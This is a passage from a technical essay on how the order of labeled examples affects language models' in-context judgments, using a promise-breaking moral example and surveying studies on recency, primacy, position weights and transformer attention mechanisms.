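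A standard deviation of 0.0197 in accuracy is compatible with many individual answers changing between orders. Suppose a model gets each of 500 questions right in 80% of orders, independently of the other questions. Its accuracy would vary across orders with a standard deviation of only 0.018, but between any two orders, an average of 32% of the questions would be right under one and wrong under the other. Li and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results can't show whether individual answers changed this much.

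Their design also doesn't repeat identical prompts. Random noise would add to both standard deviations and pull them closer together, which could partly explain why they look so similar. The concern is greatest for GPT-5 nano if, like GPT-5, it doesn't let users reduce the randomness.

It helps to report more than average accuracy, because the average doesn't show how much order matters. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports both average accuracy and worst-case accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right under every order. A model with 80% average accuracy might get the same 80% of questions right every time, so its worst case would also be 80%. If it instead had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right in each order, its worst case over six orders would be about 26%. Testing more orders can lower the worst case but never raise it, so a figure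 based on a sample of orders can understate order sensitivity.

Different measures of order effects can give different results. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model's flip rate, the share of questions on which its answer changed when the options moved, fell only from about 55% to about 53% when the model reasoned first. But a measure of how unevenly it recognized the right answer across positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81. The model mostly stopped favoring particular positions, though its answers were still about as unstable. For moral queries, the flip rate has the further advantage of not requiring a correct answer, which contested cases may not have.

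### Checking that the test works

A model that ignores the labeled cases will pass any shuffling test, so a good test includes a task where order should matter. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* paired its odd-one-out task (768 participants) with the task whose offers depended on earlier answers (1,295 participants). For each participant and each choice to be predicted, it measured the variance of the predicted probabilities across 50 random orders of the earlier trials. The near-zero variance in the first task is convincing because the models were sensitive to order in the second. However, the models had been fine-tuned on human choices, and the comparison includes only one task of each kind. For moral cases, the prompt stating that newer verdicts replace older ones could serve as the task where order should matter.

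Another check is to compare the language model with a learner whose correct behavior is known, giving both the same evidence. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a curve from a few of its points and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They gave the Gaussian process and a language model the same 20 points, one at a time. Some runs began with the most informative points, some began with the least informative, and some used a random order. The Gaussian process learned faster when the informative points came first, but it reached the same final state every time. The language model's final predictions could depend on the order. Its confidence also fell before recovering, and the low point came earlier when the informative points came first.

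For the promise-breaking cases, the three-rule learner can serve as the reference, since its probability for R2 takes different routes to the same 0.89.

### From a changed verdict to a changed rule

The verdict on the airport query can flip even if the model hasn't inferred a different rule, because its probability of giving either verdict may have been close to 50% all along. To find out whether the inferred rule changed, an experimenter needs a larger set of queries, chosen so that the candidate rules lead to different patterns of answers.

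Suppose an experimenter asks a model 20 questions about broken promises. In ten of them, as in the airport case, breaking the promise prevents serious harm but upsets someone. In the other ten, breaking it hurts nobody and prevents no harm. Under R1, breaking a promise is always wrong, so R1 predicts "wrong" for all 20. Under R2, only the first ten are excusable, and under R3, only the second ten. The experimenter counts how many of the model's verdicts match each rule.

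| Order of labeled cases | "Not wrong" on emergencies | "Not wrong" on harmless cases | Matches R1 | Matches R2 | Matches R3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, C, B | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 11 | 11 | 9 |

The rule that best describes the model changes from R2 in the first order to R1 in the second. In the third order, no rule fits well because the model's verdicts have become inconsistent, so it hasn't adopted a new rule. If the model reports probabilities, summing the log probabilities it gives to each rule's verdicts uses more information than counting matches.

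The battery also needs queries on which all three rules agree, such as a promise kept at no cost. A model that answers "wrong" to everything would match R1 on all 20 queries above, but it would differ from R1 by calling a kept promise wrong.

Lei and Cooper similarly fitted several types of curve, such as straight lines and bell shapes, to a model's predictions and picked the best with a score that penalizes curves with more adjustable parameters. Moral rules need a similar penalty, because a rule with enough exceptions can fit any set of verdicts. The experimenter should also allow the answer "none of these", since some candidate will always rank first even if they all fit badly.

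Their results also support asking each query in a separate prompt. When models predicted all the points in one reply, later answers built on earlier ones and fit the original evidence less well. Changes to the prompt also had less effect on the answers, so asking all the queries at once could make an order effect look smaller than it is.

The experimenter can also ask the model to state its rule after each order. In a test by Lei and Cooper, models chose a description such as "linear increasing" or "periodic" for a few points from an unknown curve. In some cases a model's numerical predictions rose steadily while its description was "unclear" or "linear decreasing". A model might likewise state R2 after every order and still apply R1 after some of them. To check for this, a person can apply the stated rule to the battery without seeing the model's verdicts, and the experimenter can then compare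 the two sets of verdicts. The experimenter should ask for the rule in a separate prompt, because a rule written before the queries could influence the answers.

### Equal verdicts held with different firmness

Two orders might lead to the same verdicts and the same stated rule but leave the model more open to new evidence after one of them. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads. But if the next toss is heads, Laplace's rule of succession raises the first estimate to 60% and the second to only about 51%. (This is the formula (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) given earlier, with r heads and s tails.)

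Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model can give the same answer to two versions of a problem but update differently on new evidence. They presented 64 coin tosses either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, which should make no difference to a Bayesian learner. They then picked cases in which the two versions led to estimates within 0.02 of each other and added the same 16 new tosses to both. In five of six models, the two estimates moved by different amounts. Four models' estimates moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record, while Qwen3.8-27B's moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary.

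To put a number on this, they varied the share of heads in the old tosses (π) and in the new ones (κ) and fitted a line to the model's estimates after the new tosses:

$$p = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here a and S measure the influence of the old and new tosses, m is the number of new tosses, and w is how many new tosses the old belief is worth. For a Bayesian learner, 64 old tosses are worth exactly 64 new ones. Across nine models, they were worth 20 to 53 when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, the old tosses were worth 58 to 67 new ones in both versions.

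So a model can give the same answer to two prompts and still update more readily after one of them, at least when the prompts present coin tosses in different formats. The study didn't vary the order of the evidence, so we don't know whether this also happens with shuffled cases. An experimenter could test this by adding the same new case after each order and comparing how far the answers move. The layout would have to stay constant, because some of these models nearly ignored new tosses on the same line as the old record but responded when the same tosses were on a separate line.

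In the promise-breaking example, the new case D might be a man who breaks a promise to meet a friend because he is pulling a child from a river. The friend is upset, and the verdict is "wrong". This counts against R2, and the three-rule learner's probability of "not wrong" on the airport query falls from 0.81 to 0.48 whatever the order of A, B and C. A model might give 0.81 after both A, C, B and B, A, C, so the original shuffling test would find no difference between them, but adding D might then lower the probability to 0.75 after the first order and 0.40 after the second.

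## Finding whether the first or the last cases count most

A shuffling test can show that order changes a model's verdicts without showing which positions cause the change. Recency is extra weight on the last cases, and primacy is extra weight on the first. If a prompt lists moral cases and ends with an exception, a model with strong recency may treat the exception as the rule, while a model with strong primacy may barely use it.

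No published study seems to have estimated position weights for labeled moral cases. The promise-breaking numbers below are calculations, and the experiments used other material.

### A learner that halves older evidence

Suppose the three-rule learner gives the last case full weight, the case before it half, and the case before that a quarter. To halve a case's weight, the learner halves the logarithm of its likelihood, which is the same as taking the likelihood's square root. Writing x_j for the case in position j of n, and w_j for the weight of that position:

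$$P(R \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(x_j \mid R)^{w_j}, \qquad w_j = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-j}$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives Bayes' rule again.

In the order A, B, C, case C has full weight and favors R2 over R3 by nine to one. Case B would favor R2 over both other rules by nine to one at full weight, but at half weight the ratio is only three to one. Case A fits all three rules equally well, so its weight makes no difference. R2 ends up 3 times as probable as R1 and 27 times as probable as R3, so its probability is 27/37, or 0.73. In the order A, C, B, case B has full weight and R2's probability is 27/31, or 0.87.

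| Order | Probability of R2 | "Not wrong" on the airport query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, C, A | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| B, A, C | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| C, B, A | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| A, B, C | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| C, A, B | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| A, C, B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Bayesian learner, any order | 0.89 | 0.81 |

This learner answers "not wrong" in all six orders, so its flip rate is zero even though the probability varies by 25 percentage points. It is less confident than the Bayesian learner in every order because it always discards some evidence. Comparing the orders would reveal the recency effect but not the lost evidence.

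Halving is within the range that Gupta and colleagues found across eight models, whose discount factors ran from 0.31 to 0.91, with 0.49 for Gemma-2-2B. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same formula as above, raising the learner's previous posterior to a power before adding each new observation. They report that instruction-tuned models discounted old evidence more than the original models did, which conflicts with Gupta and colleagues' result for Mistral-7B.

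Even without the change halfway through the data, these fits could not have shown primacy, because Zhang and colleagues allowed only factors up to 1. A model that gave extra weight to early evidence could at most have looked like one with a perfect memory. To find out whether early or late cases count more, an experimenter has to let the weight of each position vary freely.

### Estimating a weight for each position

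The most direct method is to move one informative case through every position while the other cases keep their order. The other cases should be neutral between the rules, like case A, because moving the informative case also shifts some of them. For example, moving B from the middle of A, B, C to the end also moves C to the middle, so if C isn't neutral, the change in the verdict reflects both moves.

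When the examples are B and two neutral cases, the halving learner gives "not wrong" a probability of 0.47 on the airport query if B comes first, 0.58 if it comes second and 0.75 if it comes last. This recency effect is strong enough to reverse the verdict. The Bayesian learner gives 0.75 in all three orders.

Another method keeps the cases in the same order and changes one verdict at a time. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, did this with four small open models that had to infer an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words. They replaced one answer with an answer from a different rule, trying each position in turn. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, depending on the position. It still fell when there were seven correct examples and only one wrong one. In the arithmetic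 task, when a wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the wrong example's rule 81% of the time. A similar test for moral cases would reverse the verdict in each position in turn and check which rule the model then applies. But this measures how a model handles a conflict, and positions might count differently when all the cases agree.

A regression can use every order at once. For each query, the experimenter models the log-odds of "not wrong" as a baseline plus the evidence from each case, multiplied by the weight of its position:

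$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, e_j$$

Here b is the log-odds when the prompt has no labeled cases, and e_j is the evidence from the case in position j. To measure a case's evidence, the experimenter shows it alone and subtracts b from the resulting log-odds. For the airport query, the evidence is 0 for A, 1.67 for B and 0.46 for C. Fitting the halving learner's six answers by least squares gives weights of 0.29, 0.54 and 1.00, close to the true values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The Bayesian learner gets 0.94 in every position. (Its weights fall slightly short of 1 because evidence about rules doesn't add up exactly when converted into evidence about a verdict.)

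Reordering one set of cases doesn't change the total evidence, so an experimenter who also estimates b from those orders can find only the differences between the weights, not their general level. Fixing b from a prompt without cases, as here, solves this, as does pooling several sets with different amounts of total evidence.

The regression also assumes that the effects of separate pieces of evidence on a model roughly add up on the log-odds scale. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with biology results. Models saw a finding that supported a hypothesis, an altered version that opposed it equally strongly, and both together, with results for the pair averaged over the two orders. For GPT-5.6-sol, the effect of the pair differed from the sum of the separate effects by only 0.26 decibans, where ten decibans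 multiply the odds by ten. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the difference was 7.54 decibans, more than a fivefold change in the odds. Position weights would mean little for a model like that, and moving a single case would be the safer method.

### Copying the last label or the most similar case

A model can appear to show recency by repeating the last label, without giving the last case more weight as evidence for a rule. On the airport query, label repetition is hard to distinguish from the halving learner's behavior, because B is both the strongest evidence for R2 and the only case labeled "not wrong", so putting B last favors "not wrong" either way.

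A query about a broken promise that hurts nobody and prevents no harm can distinguish the halving learner from a model that copies labels. Only R3 excuses that act, and the halving learner gives R3 a probability of about 3% in both A, B, C and A, C, B. Its probability of "not wrong" therefore stays at 0.12 or 0.13, whichever case comes last. The label-copying model would move toward "not wrong" on this query too when B comes last.

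Another check is to use a query with no content. *Calibrate Before Use* gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive review, in that order, and then asked it to label the text "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 62%, although "N/A" favors neither label. An experimenter can likewise replace the moral query with "N/A" after each ordering of the examples. If the answer tends to match the last label, at least part of the apparent recency effect comes from copying that label.

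Similarity to the query is another possible explanation, since the airport query closely resembles the hospital case. The experimenter can test this with a query in which a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he is putting out a fire in a neighbor's kitchen, and the friend is upset. R2 excuses this too, so the halving learner again gives 0.68 and 0.80. A model that mainly matches the query to similar cases should react less to the position of the hospital case here, because a kitchen fire has little in common with a trip to hospital. The experimenter can also add a regression term that multiplies each case's similarity to the query by its position.

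Some experimental evidence supports this precaution. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied small models that labeled sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". Reordering twelve examples left the average strength of the right answer unchanged, but on half the prompts it changed the odds by a factor of more than 2.7. The response was stronger when the last example of the query's own kind was near the query. The models also tended to repeat the last label, but other attention heads normally canceled this tendency. So a model can have no position bias on average and still answer many individual queries differently after a shuffle.

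Models can copy particular answers as well as class labels. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) transferred internal activations between prompts that paired names with different answers. The transfer failed to carry over the intended pairing 38% of the time, and Kim attributes 72.7% of the failures to a bias toward recent examples. None of the failures came from the model falling back on the answer it would have given without examples.

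### Evidence for recency and for primacy

The classic evidence for recency comes from *Calibrate Before Use*, though it mostly concerns labels. The study's smallest GPT-3 model (2.7 billion parameters) read four labeled film reviews and then labeled new ones. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, the model labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, matching the last example rather than the majority. Reordering one set of four reviews changed accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Accuracy still differed widely between prompts with 16 examples.

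The same study looked at factual questions, where each of four examples had its own answer. GPT-3 repeated the third answer most often, in 29.9% of its predictions, compared with 26.8% for the fourth. But the third answer was correct more often. After subtracting how often each answer was correct, GPT-3 over-repeated the answers by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points from first to last, which shows a recency effect. A moral test with unbalanced labels would need the same correction.

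Later papers sometimes confuse this result with a different one. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* cites it alongside a study of ChatGPT, as if that study supported it. As *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) explains, the study found that ChatGPT too often chose labels listed early. It tested the order of answer options, not the order of examples.

The cleanest recent measurement comes from Igoe and colleagues, who placed one strong piece of evidence for a biological hypothesis first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten findings. The other nine were neutral and stayed in the same order. Each model then stated a probability that the hypothesis was true. The position-1 bias is the log-odds with the strong finding first minus the average log-odds for the other three positions, so a positive value indicates primacy. The study used 256 hypotheses in each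 of three areas of biology.

| Model | Position-1 bias, in decibans | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

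Ibis0 is a group of Qwen3 models trained to give accurate probabilities. The classifier version outputs a number directly, while the others write their answers as text.

These effects are small. A bias of 1.01 decibans would turn a probability of 50% into about 56%, and one of 0.27 would shift it by about 1.5 percentage points. By comparison, the halving learner would score −3.6 with B and two neutral cases. The direction of the bias differs between models, and GPT-5.6-sol shows no clear bias. In both matched pairs, reasoning before answering lowered the bias by about half a deciban, which turned Ibis0's slight primacy into a slight preference for later positions.

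The design also shows why comparing only the first and last positions can mislead. For Ibis0 without reasoning, the strong finding had about as much influence in tenth place as in first, but less in between, so testing only those two places would have suggested that position made no difference.

Other recent work found larger primacy effects. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured position bias in Google's Gemma 4 under ten test conditions and describes the primacy as reliable in direction but highly variable in size. On the natural log-odds scale, the bias was 0.88 in one condition and 0.17 in another, whose prompt had a different heading and body and an extra cue. Results like these make it hard to treat GPT-3's recency as a general property of language models, although the studies measured different things. The GPT-3 result was about which labels the model repeated, while Igoe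 and colleagues measured how far a piece of evidence moved a stated probability.

*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* also reports a primacy bias, but only for the position of its whole block of five examples. The block went at the start or end of either the system prompt (the general instructions to the model) or the user's message. Across ten open models, the start of the system prompt usually gave the best accuracy, though the best place varied with the task and model, and Llama3 70B did much better on maths problems with the examples at the end. Putting the examples at the end of the user's message also places them after the question, which changes how the prompt is organized. The five examples always stayed in the same order, so these results don't show whether the first or last example in the block counts more.

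### Blocked and mixed sequences

Position weights matter more when cases are grouped by verdict. If a prompt has four "wrong" cases followed by four "not wrong" cases, the halving learner would give the second block 94% of the total weight. In a mixed sequence, both labels have cases near the end, so the weight is split more evenly.

People sometimes learn a simple rule better when they see examples one category at a time instead of mixed together. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) tested whether neural networks do too. The network saw 32 labeled items in one of these two orders and then classified new ones. The items varied along two features, comparable to a line's length and angle. When a single feature determined the category, the network did better after seeing one category at a time.

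But the researchers had trained this network on many similar tasks, using blocked examples, and found that the training data determined whether the advantage appeared. They tested language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, only on a different task, which was to learn the grid positions of colored animals. Color determined one coordinate and species the other. The models saw nine of the 25 combinations and had to work out the rest. Both did better when they saw all the animals of one color and then all the colors of one animal, or the reverse, than when the nine were shuffled. These blocks grouped related examples whose answers differed, so the result doesn't show that a prompt should put all the "wrong" cases together.

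Evidence on grouping by label points the other way. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) had reported a few months earlier that grouping examples by label made language models perform worse in long prompts. A recency effect would help explain this, because the last group would have the most influence.

More recent work with synthetic data suggests that an early block can also keep its influence. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions. They then gave the networks up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and tested their predictions on the quadratic function. The more linear examples came first, the worse the prediction. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before. Training had never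 included a switch between functions, so it did little to teach the networks to discard the earlier block. Nobody seems to have repeated Russin and colleagues' category comparison with current language models, or tried it with moral cases.

### What may decide the direction

Researchers have tested several factors that could make a model favor early or late cases, but they often measured only the size of the order effect.

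The effect of order can depend on the number of cases. Bertsch and colleagues found that long prompts were less sensitive to shuffling than short ones. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) confirmed this for classification, but on reasoning tasks, where the examples include worked solutions, accuracy varied more across five random orders as the number of examples grew. A moral case with only a verdict looks more like a classification example, while one with a written justification might behave more like a reasoning example. Neither study shows whether adding cases can shift a model from weighting the first cases most to weighting the last cases most.

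Prompt format clearly affected the size of the bias in Gemma 4, but not its direction. The choice of model can change the direction, as Igoe and colleagues' table shows, and so can reasoning before the answer. Their results also suggest that output format matters, since the version of Ibis0 that outputs a number directly had the strongest primacy effect. But that version also had a different training objective, so the output format may not be the only cause.

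The remaining factor that might matter is whether the model answers after every case or only at the end. None of these experiments compared the two procedures while holding the cases and their order fixed. Estimating position weights from the final answers under each procedure would show whether the first or the last cases count most under each.

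## How a transformer's design makes it sensitive to order

Position biases start with how a transformer processes its prompt. In most current language models, the internal representation of a case depends on the text before it, and the model also encodes how far apart words are. Either feature can make a prediction depend on order, but neither determines the size or direction of the effect. The evidence below comes from synthetic data and other kinds of text, because nobody seems to have traced these mechanisms with moral cases.

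### Where order enters the calculation

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads score how relevant other tokens are to a given token and turn the scores into weights that sum to 1. They use the weights to average information from those tokens, then add the result to the token's own representation. For token i:

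$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{z_{ik}}}$$

Here h is a token's representation, v is the information another token supplies, z is the relevance score and a is the resulting weight.

The causal mask and the positional encoding make attention sensitive to order. The causal mask ends the sum at token i, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This prevents the model from using the words it is being trained to predict. The positional encoding makes the scores depend on position as well as content. In the common rotary version, a score depends on the content of two tokens and the distance between them. Without the mask and the encoding, reordering the prompt would only rearrange the terms of the sum and leave its total unchanged.

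In the order B, A, C, the model can't use either of the other promise-breaking cases when it processes the hospital case (B). In the order A, C, B, it can use both, so it might represent the hospital case as an exception to a pattern. The airport query comes last in both orders, so the model can always use all three cases when processing it, but their representations and their distances from the query differ between the two orders.

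In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) moved one example through a list of ten, keeping the others in order, and compared the final representations of one of its tokens across positions. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the similarity between two positions fell as low as 0.55. The first position differed most from the rest, because an example placed there can't attend to any others.

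### How the same design can favor early or late cases

A simplified network shows how the mask and the encoding have opposing effects. Suppose the prompt has three cases and a query, each a single token, and each layer replaces a token's representation with an average of the representations it can attend to. The table gives each case's share of the query's representation. The rest comes from the query itself.

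| Layers | Equal attention: first, second, third case | Attention halves with each step back: first, second, third case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25%, 25%, 25% | 7%, 13%, 27% |
| 2 | 52%, 27%, 15% | 18%, 24%, 29% |
| 3 | 72%, 20%, 6% | 32%, 28%, 24% |

When attention is spread equally across the cases, the first case gains weight because it also influences the query indirectly, through the later cases. When attention fades with distance, the last case counts most in a network with one or two layers, but the first counts most in a network with three. So networks with the same positional encoding can show recency when shallow and primacy when deeper.

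Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of causally masked attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Encodings that weaken distant connections counteract this. Real networks add new information to a representation instead of replacing it, which limits the concentration. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) accounts for this and finds that influence is often greatest at both ends of the prompt. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, its estimates of each token's influence had about 85% less error than estimates that ignored the added information or gave it a fixed weight.

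These results concern tokens. The first token of a real prompt usually belongs to an instruction, so the instruction may get some of the advantage of coming first, instead of the first case.

Training data also affects which positions a transformer favors. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on lists of eight labeled items followed by a query. When the relevant item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, deeper networks favored early items more strongly. When the relevant item was always first or last, networks with a positional encoding learned to favor both ends, while networks with only the causal mask learned to favor just the beginning. This supports the earlier objection that ordered training text may teach a model to treat position as informative.

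### Why removing one source leaves the other

An ordinary language model remains sensitive to order even without positional encoding. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) found that the internal states of such models still contain information about where tokens are. It conjectured that the models estimate how many tokens each position can attend to, a number that rises by one at every step. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proved that a network with a causal mask but no positional encoding can represent both the absolute positions of tokens and the distances between them.

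Removing only the mask isn't enough either, because the encoding still distinguishes the positions. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, tested all four combinations by fine-tuning versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on multiple-choice questions. They reordered the answer options, not labeled cases. These are the results for a set of science questions with mostly four options, where guessing gives 25%:

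| Causal mask | Positional encoding | Average accuracy | Right under every order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Yes | No | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| No | Yes | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| No | No | 32.1% | 32.1% |

Only the version with neither feature gave the same answers under every order, but it also lost the order of words within each sentence, which explains its poor accuracy. Egressy and Stühmer's full design restores word order inside each option, numbers word positions from the same starting point in every option, and prevents options from attending to one another. This design scored 57.8% under every order. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) also changes both the mask and the positions, but lets the reordered documents attend to one another in both directions.

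Processing labeled cases separately could discard useful information, since an exception is easier to recognize next to the rule it limits. *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning* (2025) found that many order-invariant methods do worse than ordinary prompting. It identified two requirements for a good design, one of which is letting the model interpret each example in light of the others.

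A model could also cancel the effect of order if it internally sorted the cases into a standard sequence. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proved that an attention-only transformer with a causal mask can't learn to undo a shuffle, because information can't flow from later tokens to earlier ones. Without the mask, accuracy on this task rose from chance to nearly perfect. But sorting is only one way to become insensitive to order, so the proof doesn't show that models with a mask must have order effects.

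*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a network may not be exchangeable even if its next prediction ignores the order of the earlier cases. Suppose a learner gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5 for the first verdict and 0.9 for the second, whatever the first was. The second prediction can't depend on the order of earlier verdicts, because there is only one. Yet the sequence "wrong, not wrong" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and "not wrong, wrong" has 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A shuffling test that records only the final prediction would miss this difference.

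### Causal models and prefix models

Some older language models, called prefix models, let all the tokens in the prompt attend to one another and apply the causal mask only to the answer. Xiang and colleagues compared three prefix models from Google's Flan family with four causal models (two Llama 2 chat models and two Vicuna models). Each prompt had ten examples, which they tested in 20 random orders. They took the questions that a model got right by majority vote over all 20 orders, and measured its sensitivity as the share of those questions that it got wrong under at least one order.

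On film reviews with five possible ratings, this share was 7% to 19% for the prefix models and 45% to 58% for the causal ones. On exam questions, it was 10% to 11% for the prefix models and 18% to 25% for the causal ones. The representations followed the same pattern. When an example moved, the similarity of its token's representations typically stayed above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference in stability to the causal mask, but the models also differ in training and other features. A model that hardly uses its examples would also look stable. Flan-T5-XXL, the most stable model on film reviews, was also the least accurate, at 36%. Ignoring the examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because Flan-UL2 was the most accurate, at 55%, and still much more stable than the causal models.

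In Egressy and Stühmer's experiment, which compared versions of one model, the causal mask mattered much less. Removing it while keeping the positional encoding narrowed the gap between average accuracy and accuracy under every order by only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points across four sets of questions. However, Gemma had been trained with a causal mask from the start, so brief fine-tuning without one may not show how a model trained without it would behave. The experiment also reordered answer options instead of examples. The two studies leave open how much of the order effect in causal models comes from the mask.

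### Resetting the position numbers

Chlon and colleagues isolated the effect of positional encoding in Qwen2.5-7B by changing the position numbers assigned to tokens, without changing the text or the model's weights. In one task, called a Bernoulli task, the model predicted the next symbol from 16 examples. Each symbol had the same fixed chance of being a 1, like flips of a biased coin, so the order of the examples carried no information. The other task was designed so that the first example was the relevant one. The experiment used 64 items per task, each in 16 orders.

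| Position numbers | Bernoulli task: order variance | Bernoulli task: loss | First-example task: order variance | First-example task: loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
| Restarted in each example | 0.0002 | 0.636 | 0.0105 | 0.660 |
| Shifted at random for each example | 0.0053 | 0.683 | 0.0202 | 0.379 |

Restarting the position numbers at each example kept the word order within it but gave all the examples the same numbers. On the Bernoulli task, this cut the variance between example orders about 21-fold (calculated from unrounded values) and raised the loss by only 0.02. Randomly shifting the position numbers didn't reduce the variance, so the improvement came from matching the numbers across examples, not simply from disrupting the usual numbering.

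Restarting the count multiplied the loss on the first-example task by more than five because the task depends on which example came first. The same intervention might therefore hurt performance on a moral prompt in which newer verdicts replace older ones.

The causal mask stayed in place throughout, so it may explain some of the variance that remained after the reset. It could contribute more with moral cases, because a model may interpret a broken promise differently after reading about another one, whereas a single 0 or 1 means much the same whatever precedes it.

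### Training small transformers without positional encoding

Chlon and colleagues also trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on Bernoulli sequences. One version had no positional encoding, and the others used four common types. They measured how much each network's prediction varied across 500 reorderings of the same symbols. Without positional encoding, the variance was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding error, and with encoding it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶.

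Their conclusion that order sensitivity comes from the encoding and not from the architecture is too strong for ordinary language models. Without an encoding, the networks pooled information from all the symbols in a way that guaranteed the same output in any order. The near-zero result was therefore inevitable and only confirms the design. A causal mask would have removed the guarantee, and Gemma 2B remained sensitive to the order of answer options with a mask but no encoding.

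The results with a positional encoding are more informative because those networks could have responded to order. They barely did after training on sequences whose order carried no information. This fits the earlier result that a network that processes examples in sequence can learn to ignore their order.

A simplified calculation in the same paper suggests why order might matter less in longer prompts. It assumes that the prediction depends on the average encoding of the positions where a 1 appears. With t examples, the standard deviation across orders of the model's expected log score then satisfies

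$$\text{SD} \;\le\; \frac{L\,\sigma}{2\sqrt{t-1}}$$

where σ measures how much the encodings differ between positions and L how strongly the prediction responds to their average. If both stay the same, going from 5 examples to 17 halves the limit. This agrees with Bertsch and colleagues' finding that long prompts are less sensitive to shuffling, but the formula describes a toy model and omits the causal mask.

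### Reader heads and brake heads

Gao and Gao replaced or removed the output of particular attention heads to trace how models use labeled sentences. They studied three base models (without instruction tuning) of 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task used up to twelve examples, which were short sentences from two simple classes, such as praise and complaints.

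Each label token stores its label, and attention heads in the middle layers add the class of the sentence before it. In Qwen, replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class lowered the right answer's log-odds by 2.87, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed them by only 0.08. At the query, about 90 "reader" heads attend to label tokens whose stored class matches that of the new sentence and copy their labels.

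Other things being equal, the reader heads give the last slot roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first. In Qwen, 24 "brake" heads counter this recency bias by lowering the score of the latest label. Removing them nearly tripled the right answer's log-odds, raising them by 1.39, whereas removing 24 random heads raised them by 0.22. But without the brake heads, the model favored whichever label came last.

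The readers weight recent slots more heavily, while the brakes counteract the latest label. These effects cancel out on average but not on every prompt, which explains the earlier finding that shuffling often moved the log-odds by more than 1 without changing their average.

The balance also seems hard to change. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the parts of the model that curb recency bias, because that bias lowers accuracy on such prompts. But after 400 training steps, removing those parts had about the same effect as in a model fine-tuned on prompts with few examples.

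They later found readers and brakes in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the same circuit still worked in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. They didn't test long descriptions, tasks that require reasoning, or models much larger than these.

They also found no step that looked like inferring a rule. The models looked up a class they could already represent. If models handle moral cases the same way, reordering the examples might change which earlier verdict the query retrieves, without any shift between rules such as R1 and R2.

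### What the mechanisms suggest for moral cases

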